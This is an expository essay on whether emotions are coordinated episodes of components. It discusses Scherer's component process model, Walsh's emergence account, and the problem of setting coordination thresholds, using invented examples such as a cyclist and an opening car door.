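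The parts of an emotion don't need joining together if they are really aspects of a single state. Prinz reads Aristotle this way. Aristotle describes anger as a distressing desire for revenge, realised in the boiling of blood around the heart. On Prinz's reading, the distress, the desire and the boiling are one state described in different ways. The cyclist's pull to one side may likewise be a single state that is both an urge and a feeling. Prinz considers this the most elegant solution, but it works only for components that can't occur separately. The angry person in the meeting has the urge without the behaviour, and the listener has the feeling without the urge.

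Most theories that include several components therefore treat them as distinct. Prinz's example is the theory of Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer, who held that an emotion combines bodily arousal with an interpretation of that arousal. In 1962 they injected people with adrenaline and told them it was a vitamin that might improve eyesight. Some people knew to expect a racing heart and heavy breathing, and others didn't. Each person then spent twenty minutes in a waiting room with an actor, who either grew angry over an insulting questionnaire they both had to fill in or flew paper planes and played with a hula hoop. People who knew about the side effects showed little emotion in either case. Those who didn't know expressed outrage alongside the angry actor and joined in with the playful one.

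Schachter and Singer concluded that the same arousal becomes anger or euphoria depending on how a person interprets it. Later researchers had trouble reproducing their results, so the experiment is weak evidence. Even if the results were reliable, they wouldn't show that the interpretation is *part* of the emotion, because removing a necessary cause would make the emotion disappear, just as removing a part would. A theorist who thinks that emotions require a certain kind of thought but don't contain it could predict the same behaviour in the experiment.

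Some theorists try to unite the components by making one of them central. The psychologist Richard Lazarus chose appraisal, and Frijda chose the readiness to act. For Frijda, the cyclist's heart and arms belong to her fear because they serve her readiness to avoid the door. Prinz observes that this brings back the Problem of Parts, because if one component holds the others together, we might as well call it the emotion and treat the others as its causes and effects. Prinz's own theory similarly identifies emotions with perceptions of bodily changes that also represent our relation to the world, and treats them as simple states with complex effects.

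A defender of the whole-episode view doesn't have to accept his conclusion. One component could unite an emotion without being all there is to it, just as a hub holds a wheel's spokes together without being the whole wheel.

### The charge of extravagance

Philosophers who criticise these theories often call them unparsimonious. When someone objects that a theory of emotion leaves out a component, such as feeling or behaviour, its defenders add it. Moors calls this the add-on strategy and reports that its critics see it as an easy way out. She finds that many psychologists are untroubled by the charge. In their defence, she points out that they don't regard every component as strictly necessary, and that they describe how the components affect one another within the emotion.

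The philosopher Peter Goldie answered the charge by questioning its reliance on parsimony, the rule that we should include nothing beyond what is necessary. He suggested that we could equally well follow the opposite rule and *exclude* nothing beyond what is necessary. He appealed to the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler's saying that everything is what it is and not another thing. If fear is complicated, a simple definition of it will be wrong.

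Goldie has a point. Scientists normally ask for parsimony when a rival theory includes something extra, such as an unseen particle or a hidden force. Here, Reisenzein's definition of the cyclist's fear is shorter than Scherer's, but his account of what happened in the street includes just as much.

But Goldie's rule doesn't specify how much to include. The door was also part of the episode, and so were the cyclist's shaky legs at the traffic light a minute later. If we should leave out only what we must, we need a reason why we must leave out the door. The obvious reason is that the door isn't connected to the components in the way they are connected to one another, and this brings back the Problem of Plenty.

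### Unity over time

The components of an emotion come and go at different times, so whatever unites them has to work across time. In *Emotions in time*, Goffin and Viera address this problem as it concerns experience. In their example, Nick, who is afraid of spiders, sees one on the window. He feels his heart speed up and his muscles tense, wants to move away, and judges the spider to be dangerous. To him, this is all a single experience of fear. At the same time, he hears cars going by and smells coffee from the next room, but neither seems to him to be part of his fear.

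So it isn't enough for the parts of an emotional experience to occur together. Goffin and Viera raise this objection against Moors, who in earlier work treated emotional experience as the sum of the components that become conscious, and against Scherer's appeal to synchronization. They compare the problem to one in vision. We see a red ball rolling, not just redness, roundness and movement in the same place, and researchers have had to explain how the brain binds these features into one object.

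They propose that we experience the parts of an emotion as belonging to one causal sequence. Nick experiences the spider as causing his pounding heart and his urge to move, while the coffee plays no role in that sequence.

They support this with research on how we perceive the order of events. In an experiment by Stetson and colleagues in 2006, people pressed a button and a light flashed about 35 milliseconds later. They saw the flash as coming after the press, and felt that they had produced it. The experimenters then lengthened the delay to about 135 milliseconds, and with practice, people came to perceive the press and the flash as closer together. When the experimenters returned the delay to 35 milliseconds, people saw the flash as coming *before* the press.

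Goffin and Viera infer that the order in which we experience events doesn't simply copy the order in which they happen. From this and other studies, they argue that the brain arranges events so that causes seem to come before their effects. If it does this for flashes and button presses, it may also do it for heartbeats and urges. That last step is an extrapolation, since this experiment tested button presses rather than emotions.

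The proposal is better suited to explaining why fear feels like one thing than why it is one thing. The cyclist never experiences some of what happens to her, such as the release of adrenaline, so an experienced connection can't tie it to the rest. People can also be wrong about causes. If coffee were making Nick's heart race, he might still experience the spider as the cause, and his heartbeat would seem to him like part of his fear.

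A theorist concerned with the emotion itself could appeal to real causal connections instead of experienced ones. This would count the adrenaline as part of the emotion, but it would also count too much else. If the cyclist swerves out of fear and the swerve throws a bag out of her basket, her fear helped cause the bag's fall, but nobody would count the fall as part of her fear.

Causal connections also don't mark where one emotion ends and the next begins. When the cyclist looks back and sees the driver staring at a phone, her fear gives way to anger while her heart goes on racing. Her racing heart began as part of her fear, and now it supports her urge to shout. We could say that it belongs to both emotions in turn, or that she had one long emotion that changed its character. Ellsworth would prefer the second description, since she thinks of emotional experience as continuous rather than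 divided into separate states. To count emotions, or to say exactly when the cyclist stopped being afraid, we need a more specific connection among the components than cause and effect.

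## Is an emotion the coordination among components?

Scherer thinks that synchronization ties the components of an emotion together. He suggests that the systems behind the five components work independently for much of an ordinary day. The cyclist can plan dinner while she pedals, but once the door opens, her thoughts, legs and heart all respond to it.

### What the definition requires

Scherer defines an emotion as "an episode of interrelated, synchronized changes" in all or most of five subsystems of an organism, which correspond to the five components. The changes must be a response to an event that the organism has evaluated as relevant to its major concerns. The event can be external, like the door, or internal, like a memory.

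Requiring synchronization excludes some cases that a counting rule would include. Suppose a wedding guest's heart is racing because he has had three coffees. He is smiling for a photograph, he wants to leave because his parking is about to run out, his shoes pinch, and he has just noticed that it may rain. All five components have changed, but for unrelated reasons. This would count as an emotion even under a rule that required all five to change, but not under Scherer's definition.

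Requiring coordination doesn't rule out the bather's reaction to the slipping soap, though, because the noticing, tensing and groping are well coordinated. Scherer can exclude it only by saying that the soap isn't a major concern, which makes it hard for him to count rage over a jar as an emotion.

Scherer also uses synchronization to distinguish emotions from other states that involve liking, disliking or feeling. He rates seven kinds of state on eight features, two of which are synchronization and duration:

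| Kind of state | Example | Synchronization | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Liking a taste | Very low | Medium |
| Attitude | Hating or valuing someone | Very low | High |
| Disposition | Being an irritable person | Very low | Very high |
| Mood | Being gloomy | Low | High |
| Stance towards others | Being polite or cold | Low | Medium |
| Aesthetic emotion | Being moved by music | Medium to high | Low |
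| Everyday ("utilitarian") emotion | Fear or anger | Very high | Low |

Scherer assumed these ratings rather than measuring them. He expects strong synchronization to be brief because it takes up so much of the organism's resources. As a result, he classifies love as an attitude rather than an emotion, although thinking about a loved person can set off strong emotions. He admits this classification may seem prosaic.

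### From appraisal to synchronization

Scherer's component process model is an account of how the changes become synchronized. Sander, Grandjean and Scherer (2005) set out its steps in *A systems approach to appraisal mechanisms in emotion*. A person appraises an event in four stages, each made up of several checks. Applied to the cyclist, they might go like this:

| Stage | What the checks establish | The cyclist's results |
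|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the event is new, whether it is pleasant or unpleasant in itself, and whether it bears on a goal or need | Something has moved suddenly, it is unpleasant, and it could injure her |
| Implications | What caused it, how likely the consequences are, whether she expected it, whether it helps or hinders her, and how urgent it is | Someone is opening a door, a collision is likely, and she has no time |
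| Coping | Whether anyone can control the event, whether she has the power to, and whether she could adjust to the outcome | She can't stop the door but may get round it |
| Norms | How the actions involved compare with her own standards and other people's | The driver should have looked |

Control and power are separate checks because an event may be controllable, but not by the person it affects. In an example from Sander and colleagues, nobody can do much about flowerpots thrown by a hurricane, while a person throwing them can be stopped, but only by someone strong or persuasive enough.

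The checks can happen within a second or two because they can run at different levels, and only the highest involves conscious reasoning. The cyclist's nervous system may react to sudden movement through inborn mechanisms. She may also recognise an opening car door from experience, without thinking about it.

All the checks run at the same time, but the stages have a fixed order in which their results become definite enough to affect the rest of the body. The cyclist first has to establish that an event is relevant, because working out the cause of every passing car would be wasteful. She also can't judge whether she can cope until she knows what she has to cope with. Because the order applies to results, evidence that someone began assessing their power to cope early on wouldn't refute it, which makes the claim harder to test.

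Each result changes the other components. When the novelty check detects something new, the cyclist's heart should slow briefly and her skin should conduct electricity better, as it does when people sweat. She should turn towards the door, become more alert and give her other goals lower priority. Milliseconds later, the pleasantness check detects that the new thing is unpleasant. Her heart should then speed up, and she should want to avoid the door, turn away from it and start to feel bad. Later checks modify these changes. The model therefore predicts that her heart will slow and then speed up as the appraisal develops, rather than that fear will produce all her responses at once.

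Changes in her body or her urges can in turn alter how she appraises the door, either directly or by changing what she notices and remembers. She keeps reappraising the situation until the danger has passed or she has adjusted to it. Sander and colleagues also assume that the subsystems depend heavily on one another, so a change in one tends to bring related changes in the rest. The components therefore change together both because appraisal drives them all and because they affect one another.

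Scherer explained the purpose of this coordination to Scarantino (2015), in *The Component Process Model of Emotion, and the Power of Coincidences*. Animals in complicated surroundings can't rely on fixed reflexes, but they still have to respond fast. An animal that meets a predator may need to get ready to fight, flee and freeze before it knows which will work. That takes most of its resources, which are of little use unless they work together. Afterwards the subsystems have to return to normal, because each has other jobs to do.

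Sander and colleagues expect a vast number of different emotions, because appraisals and responses can combine in so many ways. Words like "fear" and "anger" name patterns that recur often, which Scherer calls modal emotions. This partly explains when the cyclist's fear ended. A rise and fall in synchronization could mark the beginning and end of the whole episode, but it might not mark the change from fear to anger, because her components could stay synchronized throughout. Scherer would look for that change in her appraisals, as they moved from danger to blame. If they shifted gradually, there may have been no exact moment when she stopped being afraid.

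### A condition, a pattern or a sign

The statement that emotions involve coordination can mean three different things:

- **Coordination is a condition.** An emotion consists of changes in the components, but they count as an emotion only if they are coordinated. Similarly, a duet consists of two people singing, but only if they sing together.
- **The coordinated pattern is the emotion.** A Mexican wave is a pattern in the way spectators stand up and sit down. It travels round the stadium although every spectator stays in the same place.
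- **Coordination is a sign.** An emotion is a single underlying state that causes the changes, and we infer it from them. If every phone in a room buzzes at once, we infer that someone has sent out an alert.

In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Plutchik treated coordination as a sign of emotion. According to Scarantino, in *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science*, Plutchik regarded emotions as hypothetical states whose properties we have to infer from various evidence, and compared them to atoms and genes.

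Suppose the cyclist had taken a drug that kept her heart slow. If coordination is a condition, her fear lacks one of its usual parts but can still be fear, because most of the components changed together. If fear is the pattern, her pattern is slightly different, and we have to decide how far a pattern can vary and still be fear. If coordination is only a sign, she may be just as afraid as she would have been without the drug, but we have less evidence of her fear.

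Suppose a stronger drug blocked every change except the underlying state. Plutchik could still say that she was afraid, but a theorist who requires coordinated changes would have to deny it.

Scherer's definition best fits the view that coordination is a condition an episode must meet to be an emotion. It equates the emotion with an episode of changes and adds that the changes must be synchronized. He also lists synchronization as one of several features of emotions, though one of the most important. In 2012, he and the philosopher Kevin Mulligan proposed a partial definition that they hoped different disciplines could accept. It requires, among other things, that an emotion be directed at something, include bodily changes that the person feels, and be triggered by at least one appraisal, but it doesn't mention synchronization. This omission would be odd if Scherer thought that an emotion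 simply *was* synchronization, though it doesn't mean he had given up the requirement, since the list was meant to be incomplete.

Elsewhere, Scherer comes closer to identifying the emotion with the pattern of coordination. He writes that the "special nature" of emotion lies in the coordination of all these systems, and Sander and colleagues call synchronization the "defining specificity" of emotion episodes. But these phrases can also describe what distinguishes emotions from other states, which need not be what an emotion is. Being unmarried distinguishes bachelors from other men, for example, but a bachelor is a man rather than the state of being unmarried.

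### What is supposed to emerge?

Scherer's talk of emergence is better evidence that he sometimes identifies an emotion with its pattern. In *Emotions are emergent processes*, Scherer (2009) recommends modelling emotion as a nonlinear dynamic system, meaning one that changes over time and need not respond in proportion to what acts on it. Something is emergent, roughly, if its parts determine it but it has features that are new in relation to them. A Mexican wave, for instance, travels round the stadium at a certain speed, although no spectator moves round the stadium.

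In Scherer's theory, the results of the appraisal checks act directly on the components. Scarantino explains that no mechanism is dedicated to synchronizing them. The emotion is a consequence of ordinary appraisal, much as a stadium wave is a consequence of people copying their neighbours. Other appraisal theorists, such as Ira Roseman, think that appraisals activate an evolved program that selects a suitable set of responses.

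Grandjean, Sander and Scherer (2008) argue in *Conscious emotional experience emerges as a function of multilevel, appraisal-driven response synchronization* that conscious experience, rather than the emotion itself, emerges from synchronization. For Scherer, that experience, or feeling, is one of the five components of an emotion. This raises a small puzzle, because feeling is supposed to be both one of the things that synchronize and a result of their synchronizing. Perhaps the other four components synchronize first, and the feeling follows and then affects them.

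In *Emotions as emergent properties*, Walsh (2023) reads Scherer as identifying an emotion with the pattern that its components form over time. She notes that he never shows that this pattern meets the usual philosophical conditions for emergence, so she tries to show it herself. She argues that the components determine the pattern because they make it up, and that the pattern is new in the sense that we can't predict it from the state of the components beforehand, even if we also know what is about to happen.

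Walsh considers an obvious objection. The state of a car's engine isn't enough to predict that the car will speed up, since we also need to know that the driver is about to press the pedal, but nobody thinks acceleration is mysterious. She replies that a given engine responds to the pedal as its designers intended, whereas people respond differently to the same event because their histories differ. When another driver cuts in, one person may be furious, another mildly annoyed, and a third may keep admiring the view.

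Her reply shows that emotions are hard to predict, but this may only reflect how little we know about people's histories. If we knew enough about the furious driver's past, we might have predicted the fury. Walsh accepts that this novelty concerns what we can know, so it gives us no reason to think that an emotion is more than its components and the ways they affect one another.

A dynamic theory can also explain why some patterns recur without an inborn program for each emotion. *The Emergence of Emotion* suggests that fear could be an attractor, a state in which a system tends to settle, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Most people would reach much the same state because they all face threats and learn to escape them.

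### The art student

Walsh is mainly interested in a practical difficulty that she calls the boundary problem, following the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti. The parts of the body involved in emotions are active all the time. For example, people also use the muscles that make a frightened face to bite, squint and speak. The problem is to say what distinguishes emotional moments from unemotional ones if both involve the same parts.

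She answers that the components constrain one another during an emotion, so each has fewer options than usual. A bowl constrains a marble by limiting how far it can roll. In living things, the constraint often comes from feedback, in which a system's output becomes part of its input. The effect of an event then depends on the state the system is in. For example, the same light that delays the body's daily clock in the early evening moves it forward shortly before dawn.

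Walsh illustrates this with a student painting in an art class. The student is calm, and her thoughts drift from lunch to whether she will get an A. Then the boy beside her accidentally elbows her while changing brushes. The pain startles her and her heart speeds up. His face is hard to read, but because she is worked up, she sees hostility in it and decides he meant to hurt her.

This thought makes her heart beat faster still and her cheeks redden. Her agitation strengthens her belief that he is a bully. When he apologises, apparently sincerely, she doesn't believe him. She walks out, going over what he did to her painting. Walsh adds that a friend might then hug her in the corridor and calm her down. The student would begin to consider other explanations, and her heart would slow.

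At first, she could think about almost anything and her heart rate could vary. During her anger, her thoughts keep returning to the boy's guilt and her heart rate keeps rising. Each makes it harder for the other to change. Walsh proposes that this mutual restriction distinguishes the episode from the body's constant activity.

The account explains well why anger can outlast the reason for it. Her thoughts and her heartbeat reinforce each other, so the anger continues after the pain fades, and even the boy's apology becomes part of it. If his elbow had caused the two separately, both might have faded with the pain.

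However, the student is an invented example, and the research Walsh cites supports only parts of the loop. In one study, people who reported more angry brooding had more activity in the right anterior insula, a brain region that helps monitor the state of the body. That is consistent with thoughts and arousal intensifying each other, but a correlation doesn't show which affects which.

In the example, bodily arousal also comes before the hostile interpretation, which seems to conflict with Scherer's view that appraisal comes first. Scherer could reply that the student's nervous system first registered the blow as sudden and unpleasant, and that her belief that the boy meant it was a later appraisal check. That is plausible, but it makes appraisal so basic that almost any reaction to pain will begin with an appraisal.

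### One cause or mutual influence?

Things can change together without affecting one another. Suppose a firework goes off behind a man, and he blinks, his heart rate jumps and he spills his drink. A recording would show all three at nearly the same moment, but the bang may have caused each one separately, without any of them affecting the others.

A common cause isn't in itself a problem for Scherer, because he thinks appraisal drives all the other components. Unlike the bang, appraisal is part of the person's response. If the man appraises the bang as a gunshot, and that appraisal quickens his heart and makes him want to take cover, these changes are coordinated in a way that three separate reflexes wouldn't be.

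In Scherer's model, the other components feed back into appraisal, so the appraisal is partly a product of the changes it is supposed to explain. This makes it less attractive to identify the emotion with the appraisal, or with some state the appraisal produces, and to treat the other changes as signs of the emotion, as Plutchik does. That view would be more plausible if influence ran only from appraisal to the other components. Walsh's theory depends even more heavily on feedback, because components that merely shared a cause would not constrain one another.

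To find out whether components affect one another, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the others. Scherer and Moors describe several ways to do this, such as raising the heart rate with an injection or a run up the stairs, or contracting a facial muscle with an electric current. If a faster heartbeat made the art student readier to see hostility in the boy's face, that would be evidence for Walsh's loop. If it made no difference, the two might just have a common cause. Schachter and Singer's adrenaline experiment was roughly this kind of test, and its results have been hard to reproduce.

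Even clear evidence that the components influence one another would not settle what an emotion is. Moors, in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, accepts strong causal relations among the components and still rejects emotion as a scientific category. Many things have parts that affect one another, and we don't have a special name for each such group of parts.

### Why isn't a sprint an emotion?

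Hard exercise coordinates the body at least as thoroughly as fear does, yet a person can exercise hard without being afraid, angry or happy. When a woman sprints up a hill in training, her heart, lungs and legs work in step. Her attention narrows to the next few metres, she is determined to keep going, and she feels the strain. The components also constrain one another. As her legs tire, she lowers her estimate of how far she can get and eases off, which lets her breathing recover.

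Scherer can exclude the sprint because the runner's heart sped up when her muscles needed more oxygen, not because she evaluated some event as important to her. This reply works, but it relies on appraisal, since the sprint is as well synchronized as his theory could require. So coordination can't be enough for an emotion, even if every emotion requires it.

The sprint is a more serious problem for anyone who identifies emotions with coordinated patterns, because the runner has such a pattern. Anyone who holds this view has to specify which patterns are emotions. Walsh could require that the feedback pass through an appraisal of the right kind, as it does when the art student blames the boy. The runner's estimate of her own strength wouldn't qualify. But then the kind of appraisal distinguishes anger from exercise, since both involve mutual constraint.

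Real cases are often mixed. If the same woman sprints up the station steps to catch the last train home, she may well be anxious, and the possibility of missing it is an event that matters to her. Her heart beats faster partly because of the steps and partly because of her anxiety. Her heartbeat is therefore synchronized with both her legs and her worry, and we can't tell from the synchronization how much of it belongs to the emotion.

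The sprint is much less of a problem for a theorist who treats coordination as a sign of emotion. Signs can mislead, and when a sprinter's heart and legs speed up together, the obvious explanation is exertion rather than fear.

### Does emotion organize or disorganize?

The psychologist P. T. Young took nearly the opposite view from Scherer. He described emotions as acute, intense and disturbing, and held that they disorganize us. Many everyday cases support this view. For example, a man who thinks someone is following him fumbles with his keys, and a furious speaker loses track of the argument.

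Robert Leeper, another psychologist, objected in 1948 that emotions mainly work as motives. Scarantino reports that Leeper thought emotions "arouse, sustain, and direct activity", and that a stronger emotion governs behaviour more reliably. Leeper accepted that extreme emotion can be disruptive but regarded this as the exception.

Elizabeth Duffy replied the same year that she could find nothing in Leeper's account to distinguish emotions from other motives. In *Emotion: An Example of the Need for Reorientation in Psychology*, Duffy (1934) had already listed disorganized behaviour and degree of arousal among the marks psychologists used to try to identify emotion. She suggested that they kept failing because emotion, in the form they were looking for, might not exist. Her reply to Leeper also applies to theories of coordination, because hunger organizes behaviour too, so organization can't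 be what makes a state an emotion.

In 1967, Herbert Simon proposed a mechanism that allows for both disruption and organization. He argued that any creature with several goals needs an interrupt system, which detects more urgent needs while the creature is busy with something else and makes it drop its current goal to deal with them. Simon saw a close connection between such interruptions and much of what we call emotional behaviour. Howard (1928), in *A Functional Theory of the Emotions*, had described a similar sequence. When a person has no ready response to a situation, their responses conflict, and a second process then overcomes the disorganization and prepares a suitable response.

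On this view, Young and Leeper each described half of what happens. The door disorganizes the cyclist's steady pedalling and her plans for dinner, and her fear organizes a response to the door. Scherer allows for both, writing that an important event "disrupts the flow of behavior" and that the subsystems must then work together to deal with it.

The man with the keys is a harder case because his fear disrupts what it should help him do, which is get indoors. Scherer could still say that the components of the man's fear are synchronized, since he sees a threat, wants to escape, and has a heart and muscles ready for running. A body that is ready to run is bad at fitting a key into a lock, but synchronized changes need not produce skilful action.

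This defence requires a generous reading of Sander and colleagues, who reserve the word "emotion" for periods when several subsystems are synchronized "to produce an adaptive reaction". If the reaction had to succeed, the man's panic would not be an emotion. But they more likely mean that the function of synchronization is to produce such reactions, and something can have a function that it performs badly. A leaking heart valve, for example, still has the function of keeping blood flowing in one direction.

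Young could also have made the stronger claim that powerful emotions disorganize the components themselves, not just behaviour. A mourner may laugh at a funeral, or want to leave and be unable to move. If such cases are typical, the components should become less correlated as an emotion grows stronger. Scarantino and several other theorists sympathetic to basic emotion theory expect the components to change together more closely as the emotion intensifies. Measuring coherence could help decide between these predictions.

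## How much coordination would be enough?

Scherer's definition requires synchronized changes in all or most of the components, but it doesn't specify how closely synchronized they must be. The cyclist's components presumably change together very closely when the door opens, and less closely when a red light mildly irritates her. Below some level, there is too little coordination for an emotion, and anyone who applies the definition to a borderline case has to decide what that level is.

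### Three matters of degree

In *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion* (2014), Moors shows that three conditions appraisal theorists use to separate emotions from other episodes have the same problem, which is that they come in degrees. The conditions are relevance to a central goal, synchronization, and what Frijda called control precedence, which means that the urge to act takes priority over the person's other goals. Goal relevance varies in two ways, because an event can matter more or less to a goal that is itself more or less central.

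These conditions therefore only let us say that one episode is more emotional than another. For example, the cyclist's reaction to the door is more emotional than the bather's reaction to the soap. We need a threshold to say that hers is an emotion and the bather's isn't, and any threshold is partly a choice that no experiment can test. According to Moors, several appraisal theorists accept this and still find the conditions useful.

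Experiments can show, for example, how closely the cyclist's heart rate followed her urge to swerve, or whether people remember an event better when the components of their response were more synchronized. But two researchers who agreed on all such findings could still disagree about whether a given degree of coordination is enough for an emotion, just as two people can agree that a man is 180 centimetres tall and disagree about whether he is tall.

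This argument assumes that nothing special happens at any particular degree of coordination. Temperature also varies continuously, but water freezes at a particular temperature that nobody chose. If the components of emotion changed abruptly at some degree of coordination, researchers would have a good reason to draw the line there.

Even judging which of two episodes is more emotional overall can require deciding how much each condition counts. Suppose a woman is waiting for the result of a medical test. A lot is at stake for her, but she works through the afternoon with little bodily change and no urge that interrupts her. Meanwhile, her colleague's printer jams, and he drops everything to thump it, red in the face. Her episode ranks higher on goal relevance, while his ranks higher on control precedence and synchronization.

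The choice of threshold also affects research. Moors points out that researchers testing whether appraisal causes the other components of emotion have to determine whether the changes they observe are emotional. Two laboratories with different thresholds could test the same claim on different sets of episodes and get different answers.

### One episode, several scores

Researchers often estimate coordination from correlations. A correlation of 1 means two measurements always rise and fall together in proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one always falls in proportion as the other rises.

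Suppose we record four components while someone watches a frightening film: how threatening the viewer finds each scene (A), the urge to look away (B), heart rate (C) and facial expression (D). Four components make six pairs, with these invented correlations:

| | B: urge | C: heart rate | D: expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: appraisal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B: urge | | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C: heart rate | | | 0.1 |

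The mean of the six is 0.45. The viewer therefore has an emotion if the cut-off is 0.4 and doesn't if it is 0.5.

The low figures all involve the face (D), perhaps because the viewer is trying to look unimpressed. If we leave out D, the mean of the other three pairs is 0.70, which passes both cut-offs. But if the viewer's face is paralysed, so that D is absent, and we count its three pairs as zero, the mean of all six pairs is 0.35, which fails both.

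If a face never moves, its correlation with anything else is undefined, not zero, because a correlation measures how two things vary together. We can't use statistics to decide whether to count its correlations as zero or leave them out. Leaving them out seems reasonable if an emotion needs only most of its components, but counting them as zero makes more sense if expression is essential.

We could also give some components more weight. Sander and colleagues suggest that the weight each component has in a person's feeling depends on the situation. In a negotiation, where it matters how we look and sound, expression may count for more. When someone is alone and deciding what to do, appraisal may count for more. They were describing how feelings form, not how to score coordination, but a researcher could apply the same idea to the scores:

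| How we treat expression | Score | Cut-off of 0.4 | Cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its pairs count as much as the others | 0.45 | Pass | Fail |
| We leave it out | 0.70 | Pass | Pass |
| It is absent and its pairs count as zero | 0.35 | Fail | Fail |
| Its pairs count half as much | 0.53 | Pass | Pass |
| Its pairs count twice as much | 0.37 | Fail | Fail |

A cut-off therefore means little until researchers have agreed on how to calculate the score.

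### The time window

The score also depends on how we divide up time. Sander and colleagues expect the components to respond and recover at different speeds, so a change in one may lag behind a change in another.

Suppose we record the cyclist for one minute. Her urge to avoid the door is high in the third and fourth seconds and absent the rest of the time. Her heart rate is raised only in the fifth and sixth seconds. A real heart would take longer to slow down, but this keeps the arithmetic simple. Here are four ways to correlate the two:

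| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Compare them second by second | −0.03 |
| Compare each second's urge with the heart rate two seconds later | 1.00 |
| Compare their averages over six-second blocks | 1.00 |
| Use the same blocks, but start recording two seconds earlier | −0.11 |

The second-by-second comparison shows almost no relation because her urge has gone by the time her heart speeds up. With six-second blocks, both changes occur in the first block, so they appear perfectly coordinated. If we start recording two seconds earlier, the urge comes at the end of one block and the faster heartbeat at the beginning of the next, and the relation disappears again.

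Allowing for a delay seems the most sensible method, since hearts take time to respond. But if researchers try many delays and keep the one with the highest correlation, unrelated changes will sometimes look coordinated. They can avoid this by choosing the delay in advance, based on how quickly each part of the body normally reacts.

The length of the recording also matters. *A new approach for the quantification of synchrony*, which presents a method for signals whose relations change over time, explains that basic emotion theories predict that bodily responses vary together during an emotion and are less closely related at rest. A single correlation for a whole hour would mix a few seconds of fear with a long calm period, but a very short window contains too few measurements for a reliable correlation.

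### A threshold for consciousness

An episode might need a different degree of coordination to count as an emotion than it needs for the person to feel it. Grandjean and colleagues propose a threshold for feeling, at which an emotional process becomes conscious because synchronization has reached a critical level and lasted long enough.

In their account, appraisal stops as soon as one of its levels reaches a clear result, so the fast, automatic levels deal with many events before the person feels anything. The cyclist might correct a slight wobble this way. But strong synchronization is taxing if it lasts more than a moment, and automatic processes probably can't bring the body back to normal. She then needs other, usually conscious strategies, such as reconsidering how dangerous the situation is.

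This is a plausible reason for strong synchronization and consciousness to go together. It is a weaker reason to expect a critical level, because the burden and the need for conscious control could both rise gradually.

To monitor the other four components, feeling combines information about how each is changing, and how well the changes fit together, into a single representation. Grandjean and colleagues illustrate this with three partly overlapping circles:

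- **What the brain registers.** This includes changes in all the synchronized components, many of which never become conscious. The cyclist's brain may register changes in her body that she doesn't notice.
- **What she consciously feels.** This covers part of what the brain registers, such as her pounding heart, and may add something from her learned ideas about near misses.
- **What she can put into words.** "I was terrified" leaves out much of what she felt, and the word "terrified" brings in meanings that may not quite fit.

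Researchers who ask people what they felt have direct access only to the report. If the cyclist reports no feeling, she may have had none, or she may have had one that she couldn't describe or didn't want to mention. This makes it hard to find the exact point at which a feeling begins.

According to Grandjean and colleagues, a conscious feeling requires synchronized groups of neurons as well as synchronized components. Neurons within one region must first be active in step to form a stable representation of one component. The insula, for example, might represent the state of the body. Distant regions must then synchronize with one another, at slower rhythms, to combine these representations. So the theory uses "synchronization" both for components that change together, such as heart rate and an urge, and for neurons that are active in step. A high score for one kind of synchronization doesn't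 guarantee a high score for the other.

Dan Glauser and Scherer made a first attempt to test part of this in 2008. They recorded the electrical activity of people's brains as they looked at emotional pictures, and compared the times when people reported a feeling with the times when they didn't. Two fast brain rhythms differed, with widespread differences in the beta band and differences mainly towards the front of the brain in the gamma band. This is consistent with the theory, but comparing felt and unfelt reactions can't show that there is a critical level. For that, researchers would have to measure how synchronized the components were and see whether feelings began at a particular level of synchrony.

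### Can someone pass one threshold and not the other?

Suppose the cut-off is 0.4 for an emotion and 0.6 for consciousness. The film viewer, who scored 0.45, would then have an emotion without feeling it.

Sander and Delplanque (2021) would instead say that the viewer has unconscious emotional processes but no emotion. In *Unconscious emotional processing*, they hold that many emotional processes are unconscious but that full-blown emotions are felt. They consider feeling necessary for an emotion, though not sufficient, so no episode could pass the threshold for emotion without also passing the one for consciousness. They recommend that researchers study specific unconscious processes, such as an appraisal or a change in the pupils, instead of looking for "unconscious emotions".

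Other researchers they review do use that phrase, but some mean only that a person is unaware of what caused the emotion. This meaning is consistent with the view that emotions are felt.

Sander and colleagues had earlier suggested that feeling begins when the components become more closely linked than they are during their normal fluctuations. They speculated that changes in the components might become conscious at the same point.

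There may be no single point at which there is enough coordination for an emotion. In *Unconscious processes in emotion*, Scherer (2005) prefers not to divide processes into conscious and unconscious. He compares emotion to an iceberg that floats higher in a denser liquid, and suggests that more of an emotion may emerge into consciousness as mental processing becomes denser. If so, consciousness also comes in degrees, and we would have to choose a threshold for it too.

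### Setting a cut-off by convention

Researchers could agree on a minimum amount of coordination. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, points to two scientific bodies that have settled definitions by agreement. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union gave three conditions for being a planet, and Pluto became a dwarf planet. The International Association for the Study of Pain approved a definition of pain in 1979 and revised it forty years later. Ortony suggests that the International Society for Research on Emotion might follow their example.

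He regards the conditions in such a definition as proposals supported by reasons, not as discovered facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a definition of emotion should fit ordinary usage and be useful for building theories, and these two aims can help us judge the reasons. A cut-off that excluded most cases of obvious terror would fail the first aim. A cut-off would do well on the second if the episodes above it also differed from those below in other ways, such as how long they lasted or how much they disrupted other activities.

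A shared cut-off for coordination would make studies easier to compare. But if the cut-off were 0.40, for example, researchers would classify episodes scoring 0.39 and 0.41 differently even though they were almost the same. This does little harm as long as researchers remember that the cut-off is a convention.

Theorists would struggle to agree on a number, though, because they disagree about what to measure. Ortony's definition requires an emotion to be about something, personally significant, pleasant or unpleasant, conscious, and impossible to suppress, but it doesn't mention coordination. He argues that bodily changes and facial expressions can't be necessary, because many mild emotions occur without them. Quiet relief at finding one's keys might meet his definition but score very low on coordination.

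A convention can also be provisional. Moors (2022), in *Demarcation-Explanation Cycle Applied to Emotion Theories*, describes a process in which theorists start with a working definition, explain the states it covers and test the explanations. They settle on a scientific definition that separates emotions from everything else only after these tests. A cut-off of 0.4 could be part of a working definition even if nobody expected to keep it in the final one.

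### Speaking only of degrees

Another response is to give up the cut-off and say only that some episodes are more emotional than others. We use many words without a cut-off. A cook can turn down the heat under a pan that is too hot without knowing exactly what temperature counts as "hot".

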